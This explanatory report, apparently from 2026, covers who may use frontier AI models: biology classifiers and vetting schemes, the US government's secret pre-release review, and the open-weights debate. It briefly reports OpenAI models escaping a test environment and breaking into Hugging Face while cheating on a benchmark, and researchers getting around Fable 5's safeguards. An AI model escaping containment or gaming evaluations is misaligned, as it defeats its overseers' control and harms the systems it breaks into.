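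When Anthropic repeated the 85% figure in September, it described it as a fall in fallbacks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. That helps patients and pupils, but professional researchers may have noticed little change. A virologist who triggered the classifier 40 times a week in June might have triggered it almost as often in September.

The number also doesn't measure how well the classifier stops dangerous requests. A provider could cut fallbacks by 85% by recognising harmless questions better, or by switching the classifier off most of the time. Anthropic says it checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it didn't say how often the classifier misses such requests. The miss rate matters because people can try again. If a classifier catches 99% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone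 who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. At 99.99%, the chance is about 1%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a provider may notice an account that keeps trying, but outsiders need a miss rate to begin estimating the protection. Publishing an overall rate would give attackers little help. Anthropic published how many simulated cyberattacks its safeguards stopped at each level of access, and could do something similar for biology.

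As in the earlier example of rare targets, nearly everyone flagged is harmless. That may be acceptable in biology, because missing a single dangerous request could have enormous consequences.

How much a scientist loses when wrongly flagged has changed with each new model. On a general test of scientific research by agents, Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Fable 5 scored 24.7%, a difference small enough to be chance, so a biologist sent to Opus 5 in August may have lost very little. Fable 5.1 then scored 52.6% on the same test in September, while Anthropic kept the restriction on research biology. The test covers much more than biology, so these scores are only a rough guide to what biologists lost. But scientists can lose much more under the same rule when the restricted model improves and the substitute doesn't.

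### Getting access to Mythos for biology

Approved professionals can avoid the classifier through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives them versions of Claude with looser safeguards for biological research and development but keeps the other safeguards in place. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by late August 2026. In September it promised to open the programme to more scientists soon, but Mythos 5.1 was then available only to a set of US organisations. In November, Anthropic also began using the programme to give approved life science customers access to the newer Mythos 5.2.

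Anthropic's September announcement described eligible users only as vetted people doing professional work in the life sciences, and didn't explain how Anthropic chooses participants. A small biotechnology firm reading it couldn't have told whether it was worth applying, or what to fix if Anthropic turned it down. Anthropic's October rules for security firms were much more specific.

On 27 August Anthropic opened 10,000 places for scientists anywhere in the world, free for a year with standard limits or $15 a month with five times as much use. Researchers can also apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. But biologists and chemists on these plans may use only the weaker Opus-class models for their research. A professor or equivalent at an academic or non-profit institution must verify the laboratory before its students can join. Anthropic says it also screens proposals for credits for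 biosecurity risks and doesn't offer unreleased models through the credit programme.

A physicist with a free subscription may therefore use the best model Anthropic sells, while a virologist at the same university with the same subscription needs separate approval for any model above Opus.

### Getting access to GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI built a separate family of models for biologists. It launched GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026 for business customers in the US, and named the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, the equipment maker Thermo Fisher and the non-profit Allen Institute among the first users. Applicants had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have proper controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved staff in a secure system. OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September.

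OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains the current checks, which an organisation can't bypass by buying a subscription. A member of staff authorised to represent the organisation must verify its identity and describe the research and the intended use. After OpenAI's review, a verified owner or administrator accepts the terms and activates access. Each user also needs permission.

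There are two levels. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing papers, analysing data and planning experiments, and uses the older Rosalind 5.5 model. Research is for frontier biology and includes GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which OpenAI offers to a limited set of approved organisations. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly even though they have the weaker model, perhaps because more organisations qualify for Discovery and OpenAI knows less about each of them.

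Laboratories at US universities can apply through an academic plan that includes free seats. The head of the laboratory must apply, and approval doesn't extend to other laboratories at the same university. The plan doesn't include the API, so a laboratory can't connect the model to its own software.

| Applicant | Mythos 5.1 for biology, September 2026 | GPT-Rosalind, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US drug company | Possible if Anthropic admits it | May apply for either level |
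| Laboratory at a US university | Possible if Anthropic admits it; otherwise Opus | May apply through the academic plan, without the API |
| Laboratory at a university elsewhere | Not yet; Opus | Needs a business agreement with OpenAI |
| Student | Only through an approved organisation | Only through an approved laboratory or organisation |
| Researcher without an institution | Not yet; Opus | No route |

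A student's access depends on a supervisor's willingness to apply. A student who changes laboratories halfway through a doctorate might lose the model that half the thesis relies on. A university in Kenya or Brazil can apply for GPT-Rosalind, but it has to negotiate as a business customer, while an American university gets free places and a form designed for laboratories. Many foreign universities could manage the negotiation, but small ones would have the most trouble.

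Start-ups face another restriction. OpenAI allows approved organisations to use GPT-Rosalind only for their own research, so they can't build products on it for other biologists. This matters little to a large drug company, which has its own programmers and its own drugs to develop, but it prevents a three-person company from starting a business that uses the model to sell a research assistant to small laboratories.

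People who don't qualify still have some useful tools. OpenAI gives everyone its Life Sciences plugin, which connects its ordinary models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a separate scheme that lets vetted organisations use its mainstream models for biology. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that governments and companies working on biodefence may get GPT-Rosalind free if OpenAI selects them.

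### What scientists have made of it

Neyshabur's complaint that restrictions on Claude hinder medical research applies mainly to the biology classifier. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges a similar problem, saying that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. That programme, too, was for select institutions that already had agreements with the company.

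Support from scientists has been quieter. Biologists and biodefence specialists helped run the tests that the restrictions are based on, and others advised Anthropic on the new classifier. Hong and colleagues found only a modest benefit for beginners, but they don't conclude that safeguards are unnecessary. They want policy to keep changing as new experimental results come in. That position is reasonable for anyone who thinks the June classifier was too broad but still wouldn't give the public Mythos without a classifier.

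The companies and institutes that signed up for GPT-Rosalind evidently found the checks tolerable, but that isn't quite an endorsement of vetting. They had little choice if they wanted the model, and they aren't harmed when the checks delay a smaller competitor.

### Strangers, insiders and established firms

Vetting institutions greatly reduces the number of people who can misuse a model, even if the provider is bad at judging character. Suppose 100 million people use a model and one in a million wants to carry out a biological attack. If the provider limits research biology to 10,000 approved scientists, who are as likely as anyone else to be malicious, the expected number of malicious users falls from 100 to 0.01. A malicious scientist would be more dangerous than a malicious stranger. In the earlier six-stage example, the rich team was about 1,800 times as likely to succeed with the model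 as the poor one. If the scientist had the same advantage over the stranger, vetting would still remove about 84% of the risk.

The rest of the risk comes from insiders. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, though he died before any trial. His employer was the kind of institution that would easily pass OpenAI's three tests. A provider that checks an institution learns that somebody is responsible for its staff, but not what a particular employee will ask the model.

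Monitoring is the natural protection against insiders, and it works better with named users than with anonymous ones. If an approved scientist asks for something far from the research described in the application, the provider or the employer can find out why. But drug companies don't want an AI company reading their plans. Anthropic's new arrangement for large business customers keeps the data on the customer's own systems and leaves any human review to the customer by default. That is a sensible way to protect trade secrets. But if Anthropic extended it to research biology, each company would be responsible for noticing its own dangerous employees, and a company that was itself misusing the model would not report it.

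States are the hardest case. They have the money and laboratories that make CB-2 frightening, and American intelligence agencies think several of them probably have active chemical or biological weapons programmes. A state could apply through a plausible research company or avoid applying altogether. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated, determined state could have a significant chance of reaching the unrestricted model if it tried, for instance by stealing the weights, although it doesn't believe such states are making this a priority. Vetting customers doesn't prevent theft, and nobody could recall stolen weights. The restrictions are probably most effective against people in between, such as a small group with some money and one or two trained members.

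Established firms benefit from the system even if no provider intends it. A US drug company accepted in April had GPT-Rosalind for nearly five months before any foreign competitor could use it. Providers may also have commercial interests of their own. Anthropic has a physical biology laboratory and plans early drug development in areas that other companies find unprofitable, and it reportedly bought the start-up Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in shares. A spokesperson quoted in Business Standard said the laboratory isn't specifically for drug discovery, but Anthropic still works on medicines while deciding which other drug developers may use its best model. Nothing suggests that it has turned anyone away for competing with it, but it hasn't published its decisions, so outsiders couldn't tell if it had.

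These points support checking people in ways that don't depend on the size of their employer, but they don't justify giving everyone Mythos for virology. Many universities already have biosafety committees that approve risky experiments before they start, and a provider could accept a committee's approval of a project in place of a corporate security review. A student who changed supervisor could then keep access if the project stayed the same. A small company without a committee could pay to use a university's. For laboratories abroad, a provider could rely on the national authority that already licenses work with dangerous organisms, which knows far more about a laboratory in Nairobi or São Paulo than the provider's staff in San Francisco do.

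## The US government's control of access in June and July 2026

In June 2026 the US government twice limited who could use frontier AI models, a decision that AI companies had been making for themselves. It used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, which led Anthropic to withdraw them from everyone. Then it asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to customers officials had approved. Both limits ended within three weeks. But President Trump had ordered officials to set up a lasting system of early access, and the government has kept most of the system's rules secret.

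### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

An export control is a rule that requires a company to get government permission before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners. Governments have long used these rules for weapons and have more recently extended them to advanced chips. American export controls can apply even when nothing leaves the country. For example, if an engineer in Texas shows controlled technology to a colleague who is a foreign citizen, the law can treat that as an export to the colleague's country.

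On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. It suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI. The suspension included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, although Anthropic says weaker models could do the same things.

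The order took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. A payment card or network address gives some idea of a customer's location but not their citizenship. A Canadian researcher in Boston and the American at the next desk may use the same university network and even the same account. To serve only Americans, Anthropic would have needed proof of citizenship from every user, and its business customers would have had to separate their own staff by citizenship.

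Peter Swire, a professor at Georgia Tech who advised Presidents Clinton and Obama, says in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* that the government's real goal was "to block use by everyone, Americans included". On 26 June the government approved Anthropic's plan to restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. This partly supports him, because the plan would hardly have needed approval if the order affected only foreigners. But large American organisations employ many foreign citizens, which may be why the plan needed approval.

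The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained an additional classifier, which it admits flags harmless programming requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

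OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. OpenAI had already shared its plans with senior officials when Lutnick called Altman and warned him not to go ahead without approval from more agencies.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of the model, to about 20 approved partners, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI said it had sent names to the government and received feedback, and that it expected to add customers the following week. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department then cleared a broad release. The model became generally available on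 9 July.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government action | Ordered Anthropic to shut out foreign nationals | Asked OpenAI to limit the release |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Customers with access meanwhile | None until 26 June, then some US organisations (Mythos 5 only) | About 20 approved partners at first |
| Duration | 12 June to 1 July (19 days) | 26 June to 9 July (13 days) |

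OpenAI complied, but *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying it did not want this process to become the "long-term default". Altman told staff it was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI said it had agreed because this seemed the best way to reach a broad release within weeks, and that it was working with the government on a repeatable process for later models.

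OpenAI's objection is partly commercial, because a company that sells access loses money every week of delay. But OpenAI did not ask the government to stay out altogether. Anthropic also asked for government involvement under rules that are transparent, written into law and the same for every frontier developer.

OpenAI called its limit voluntary, but it had just seen the government force Anthropic's models offline and could reasonably expect something similar if it refused.

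### The executive order's framework

Trump had signed the underlying order on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, as the White House titled it, sets out a voluntary process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together, to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure.

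The order's text places the 30 days before release to the partners, although news reports often describe them as coming before public release. The order does not limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves. With the speed-ups in the earlier example, a 30-day head start on each of four models a year would be worth 24 days of ordinary progress to a partner that used them for AI research.

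Section 3(c) bars reading the framework as authorizing mandatory licensing. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have required licenses unless an existing law or a new act of Congress authorized it to.

By July the government seemed to be choosing customers for other programmes too. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter as saying that officials were deciding which organisations could use the newest models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this applied to the partner lists of both Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. The government was doing this through Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating the repair of software flaws. A White House official denied to CNBC that the White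 House approves private companies' releases.

Officials finished the framework by the start of August and discussed it with leading AI companies on 4 August, but declined to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, describes its contents using accounts from people who knew about the talks. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but apparently defines neither condition. Companies should submit models that are almost ready to launch, and their own staff may have only limited access to a model during its review. If that is right, the review would also reduce the leading company's lead, since it couldn't fully use its best model for its own research.

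The list of trusted partners is also secret. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported in September that companies badly wanted to be on it, but nobody outside the administration clearly understood how it worked. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that in June officials told the Commerce Department's model-testing centre, CAISI, to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect.

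Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the framework, the documents identifying the partners and the legal basis for the system. The administration declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October the administration said that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure. The index of withheld records lists a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

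The public therefore knows the general aims in the June order and OpenAI's short description of sending names and getting feedback. It doesn't know what makes a customer acceptable, how many customers the government has rejected, or why.

A newer agreement doesn't fill this gap, because its announced terms cover the safety of models and not how companies choose their customers. On 3 December officials met six companies that had signed the administration's AI accord, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to set minimum standards for internal controls.

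### Why a government might have the better claim

A company that releases a dangerous model keeps the revenue, while most of the harm falls on other people. Voters can replace a president but not Anthropic's board. The government also has intelligence about foreign hackers that companies lack, and it can hold every American developer to the same rule. Without a common rule, a cautious company may lose customers to a careless one.

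Even some of the administration's critics accept part of this. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agrees with Anthropic's earlier argument that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but calls the June action an arbitrary use of that power. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

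In the Center for American Progress article, Adam Conner mainly objects that the president now controls releases without explicit authority from Congress and almost entirely in secret. He argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) adds that it is unclear which models the framework covers and whether companies may share them with foreign governments.

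People on the right describe the system in much the same way as the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Adam Thierer of the free-market think tank R Street calls it a "de facto licensing regime". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the supposedly voluntary order set up involuntary approval before release.

These objections weaken the argument from elections. Congress is elected too, and it has not decided who should get early access to AI models. Secrecy also makes it hard for voters to judge how well the president is using the power. The general case for government control still holds, but it supports a public law much better than it supports the system of 2026.

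*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is more hopeful about the order. It argues that a workable mandatory system would need a government test for dangerous abilities, and that the order starts to build one. Congress could later put that test under ordinary legal rules.

### Political favour

The administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic for months before June. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Officials had reportedly raised no objection when Anthropic told them it planned to release Fable 5. Transformer suspected that they then acted largely to punish the company.

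The treatment of OpenAI is evidence against this. OpenAI had a much better relationship with the government, yet it also had to limit a model with similar abilities. Its limit was milder, which could reflect favour or just timing, since officials dealt with GPT-5.6 before its release rather than after. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing the government's reasons.

Customers could face the same problem. Conner imagines the government naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. An administration could also delay one company's model while allowing one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. Conner presents both cases as hypothetical. No public evidence shows that officials have rejected a customer for political reasons, but the secrecy that makes such abuse possible would also hide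 evidence of it.

Even if officials never abuse the list, it may discourage firms that hope to become trusted partners from criticising the administration in public. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who says the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

### Defenders and the encryption controls of the 1990s

Dozens of security experts and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They argued that cutting off access could slow the people who find and fix software flaws before criminals exploit them. They also asked officials to commit to an "open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing risks in future, according to RUSI.

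Swire agrees that banks and other critical organisations should use the best AI to check their own systems. He says the same of allies, because American banks do business with European ones, and an attacker can enter an American network through a weaker partner abroad. The order therefore left some gaps open that could eventually hurt Americans. It is hard to say how large those gaps were. The cut-off lasted less than three weeks, and defenders still had the weaker Opus 4.8.

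Swire compares the order with the American encryption controls of the early 1990s. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The government treated encryption products as munitions and tightly restricted their export so that American spies could still read foreigners' messages. As a result, companies made one product for Americans and a weaker one for everyone else. Netscape's web browser, for example, used 128-bit keys in its American version and 40-bit keys in its international one. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Computers of the time could try all of the roughly one trillion 40-bit keys, but could not come close to trying every 128-bit key.

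The Clinton administration loosened many of these controls later in the decade. The controls had made it harder for ordinary foreign businesses to protect themselves, while a determined opponent could write its own software or copy someone else's. Many websites still supported the weak export-grade encryption long after the policy changed, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick these sites, including some in the United States, into using it.

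The comparison supports Swire's warning that a rule aimed at foreigners can weaken security at home. It fits less well on enforcement, because the US government could not switch off an encryption program once someone had copied it. Fable 5 runs on servers that Anthropic controls, and it went offline immediately after Lutnick's letter. The government therefore has much more power over closed AI models than it ever had over encryption, though it has no such power over foreign models. Alan Woodward, a security professor at the University of Surrey, called the order "a very blunt instrument" and feared that foreign customers would turn to Chinese suppliers.

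### Whether power shrank or moved

When each company chooses its own customers, someone whom Anthropic rejects can try OpenAI or Google. If the government has to approve every company's customers, a single government rejection can shut someone out of all three.

Suppose three providers decide independently, and each wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants and wrongly accepts 5% of dangerous ones. About 97% of qualified applicants will get a strong model from at least one provider, but so will 14% of dangerous ones. Now suppose the government must also approve each applicant, with the same error rates and one decision that applies to all three providers. Only 0.7% of dangerous applicants will then get a model, but the share of qualified applicants who get one falls to 68%.

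| | Qualified applicants who get a model | Dangerous applicants who get a model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Providers decide alone | 97% | 14% |
| The government must also approve | 68% | 0.7% |

In practice, a criminal who fools three companies may well fool the government too, so the gain in safety would be smaller. Qualified applicants would also suffer less if officials made fewer mistakes. But the second check can only remove applicants from the list, so it doesn't help a start-up or university that no provider wanted to serve.

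The companies lost some power. OpenAI couldn't launch GPT-5.6 as planned, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could freely choose its early partners. But the government can now exclude a customer from several leading models at once, which no single company can do, so power over those outside the list has become more concentrated.

The arrangement may also strengthen the largest developers. Stan's main complaint in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) is that big companies have read the rules while open-source developers were mostly left out. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports a fear that firms outside the briefing won't volunteer for a review whose terms they don't know. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that several smaller companies attended, so the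 division is not simply between large and small. Still, a small developer that missed the briefing has to compete for cautious customers without being able to say its model passed the government's review.

RUSI's article, by Louise Marie Hurel, adds that government pressure works better on companies that negotiate alone. A developer that the government has just labelled a security risk can hardly refuse "voluntary" access. If all developers faced one published standard, officials would find it harder to demand more from a company that was out of favour. Hurel also thinks the system leaves out every other country, since allied users learned in June that they could lose a frontier model overnight.

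The government could reduce concentration by making providers serve qualified customers they would otherwise ignore. One clause of the June order takes a step toward this by directing the cybersecurity agency CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The clause doesn't mention universities or start-ups.

### Rules that would change the answer

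Published criteria would help applicants most directly. The White House argues that parts of the testing have to stay secret. That is reasonable for the test questions, because a foreign intelligence service could use them to learn what worries American officials. The argument is much less persuasive for the rules on who may become a trusted partner. Anthropic published fairly detailed admission rules for Mythos 5.1 in October without explaining how to attack anything. Hurel points out that the European Union's AI Office also gets its power to demand information and evaluate models from a published law. The US government could publish its rules too, and report how many applicants it accepts and rejects, even if it keeps some names secret.

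A rejected applicant would also need a way to appeal. The June order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, and the 2018 law on export controls exempts most of the Commerce Department's decisions from the usual procedure for challenging an agency. Conner wants Congress to require disclosure and court review, and perhaps to give itself the power to overturn a restriction. Any appeal would have to be quick, because if a judge took a year to restore a start-up's access, newer models would already have replaced the one it wanted. A judge cleared to see classified evidence could decide within days whether officials had a real security reason.

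Time limits would work even when the evidence has to stay secret. If restrictions had expired after 14 days unless officials persuaded a judge to extend them, the one on GPT-5.6 would have ended without a hearing. The restriction on Fable 5 would have come before a judge on 26 June, where Anthropic could have argued that weaker models posed the same danger. The partners' head start also needs a time limit, since the June order sets none.

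Who applies the rules also matters. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, wants frontier AI overseen by a civilian agency whose work the public can see and question. Security agencies could still supply the evidence of danger. An agency that doesn't use software flaws for spying would have less reason to delay a model that helps people repair them.

With these rules, a government check could limit the companies' power without giving the president equally unaccountable power. It would still do little to get academics early access, because officials choose partners largely for their role in security. The time limit is probably the most useful rule for a university laboratory that studies how models learn, because it lets the laboratory use the model soon after the partners do, without having to show that it has a role in security.

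## Open weights, and licences that restrict the largest companies

The US government could force Fable 5 offline, but it can't do the same to a model whose weights people have already downloaded. The government's new review framework doesn't cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The developer also gives up control, since it can't flag requests or close accounts when the model runs on someone else's computer. But some developers attach licences that require the largest companies, but not students, to ask permission, which is the opposite of how Anthropic chose its first Mythos users.

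### What researchers can do with the weights

A researcher with an API account can study only a model's answers. With the weights, they can also record what happens inside the model as it works, change part of it and see how its behaviour changes. The Chinese developer Z.ai created a good opportunity for this in August 2026 with GLM-5.3. According to its model card, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, so every improvement came from post-training. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting software flaws, an ability that grew faster than Z.ai expected. Anyone who downloads both models can compare their internal activity on the same flaw and look for what the extra training changed.

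Weights also let researchers repeat old experiments. A provider may retire a model or alter it without notice, and nobody can then check a paper that relied on it. A researcher who kept the weights and settings can run the experiment again years later. A provider also can't interrupt the work, as happened to Fable 5's users for 19 days in June. However, weights don't show what a model learned from, and few developers publish their training data.

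In October, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to study a weakness in how software companies deliver security fixes. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so a fix can be visible before users receive the update. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Mozilla can use this finding to decide how soon after a fix it must release the update. The public version of Fable 5 would generally have refused to build the attacks. Other researchers can check Epoch's result on the same model without applying for access, but Z.ai can't stop criminals from copying the method.

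In July, Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing open models, urgently needed an open model to investigate an attack on its systems. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken in while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that closed frontier models refused to analyse the attack logs because of security concerns, so Hugging Face used open models that it could run itself.

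Open models also weaken Anthropic's limit on AI development. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 39.8% on PostTrainBench, the test in which an agent has ten hours to improve a small model. Opus 4.8, the fallback for Fable 5 in June, scored 32.9%. The comparison is rough, because Z.ai ran the test itself and replaced one of the checks against cheating. But a lab that Anthropic refuses to help can probably do this kind of work about as well with an open model, which nobody can withdraw.

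### The July letter and its signatories

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face, published a letter urging Washington not to restrict open models prematurely. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that none of the companies sold access to a closed frontier model, and that reports of a new push to ban Chinese models had appeared four days earlier. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which reproduces the text.

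The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, keep customers from being locked into one provider, and let many outsiders look for faults. They also want the government to expand start-ups' and researchers' access to computing power and invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) was surprised that they also defended distillation as a legitimate technique.

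Most of the signatories stand to gain. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run models, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out the servers. Start-ups get a cheaper supplier than Anthropic, and a way to keep working if it cuts them off. It is harder to explain why OpenAI and Google signed, since good free models put pressure on their prices. But signing required little of them, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publish a model. Signing also let them avoid the criticism that Anthropic received for staying out. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only frontier lab that declined to sign.

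The signatories have a commercial interest, but they may still be right about research. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the charge of protecting large firms

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that the two companies warned policymakers about powerful open models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. OpenAI said it supported open source within a national framework, but didn't explain how it would work. Trump's adviser David Sacks replied that such scrutiny could become regulatory capture, with safety rules protecting the largest companies from competitors.

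Amodei explained his position more fully in a statement on Anthropic's website on 27 July. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a "public good" and said Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed keeping advanced chips out of China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

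The signatories concede Amodei's central point, that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They think broad access helps defenders more than attackers, while Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, where someone might quickly make a dangerous virus but a defence would take years. In cybersecurity, the Hugging Face incident fits the letter better than his argument, because a closed developer's models did the damage and open models helped the victim. Providers' refusals to help the victim were partly a failure of vetting, though, and a provider could prevent them by approving likely victims in advance.

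Sacks's objection applies even to Amodei's mild-sounding proposal for tests. A regulator might test whether a criminal could get help with an attack from a new model. A closed developer can pass by putting classifiers in front of the model, but a developer that publishes the weights of an identical model may fail because users can run it without classifiers. If it does, only closed companies would be left selling the strongest models. That would benefit Anthropic, but it would happen because the open version is easier to misuse.

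Amodei's motives are as hard to judge here as they were in the dispute over Fable 5. He opposed the ban that would have most directly protected Anthropic from cheap Chinese models, but limits on chips and distillation would also slow the companies that make those models.

### Central control and the burden of proof

Konwinski criticises Anthropic for having "assumed the decision was theirs to make" when it placed a hidden limit on Fable 5, not for deciding badly. He thinks the people who run frontier labs are mostly thoughtful, but that good intentions can't replace accountability. He also believes central control makes AI less safe. He argues that medicine and aviation improved because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes, and that few outsiders can do that with a model they can't examine.

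The events of June support him, since one government letter to one company cut off every Fable 5 user in the world. But aviation is a more awkward example for the open-weights case, because a regulator can ground an aircraft after someone finds a fault, while nobody can withdraw a model that 100,000 people have downloaded.

Konwinski compares AI with the early internet. Telecom and computing companies had strong incentives to keep networks closed, but people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed open systems that anyone could build on. The comparison works well for using a model but is weak for making one, because anyone can copy a network protocol for almost nothing, whereas Konwinski says that training a new frontier model costs billions. He therefore proposes a well-funded research commons rather than unconditional openness, and accepts that even this would not match the budgets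 of the largest labs. He hopes that smaller budgets would push its researchers towards methods the labs overlook.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when strong evidence shows an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Protection can also come from outside AI developers, since banks can block suspicious payments and sellers of laboratory supplies can check their customers. The article also lists what restrictions could put at risk. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama.

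The article relied on the claim that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". That was defensible in August 2025 but is no longer true of hacking. Mythos has since found thousands of serious flaws, and Epoch AI's Firefox attacks came from a model that anyone can download. For biology, the best trial found at most a modest benefit for beginners, while the more worrying evidence about experts comes from small exercises on paper. There is still little public evidence that criminals have done great damage with open models in particular, but a government that waited for such evidence would probably get it too late. Waiting is relatively low-risk with a closed model, because the provider can switch it off if it turns out to be dangerous. But Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the risk from releasing a dangerous model's weights as "persistent and irreversible".

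As a compromise, Chinese developers have tried offering a model through their own servers before publishing its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model much worse at hacking than the newest closed models. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains, and published them on 25 August. These pauses let testers report before a release that could not be undone, but they were short. Epoch AI published its Firefox result 65 days after Z.ai released the weights.

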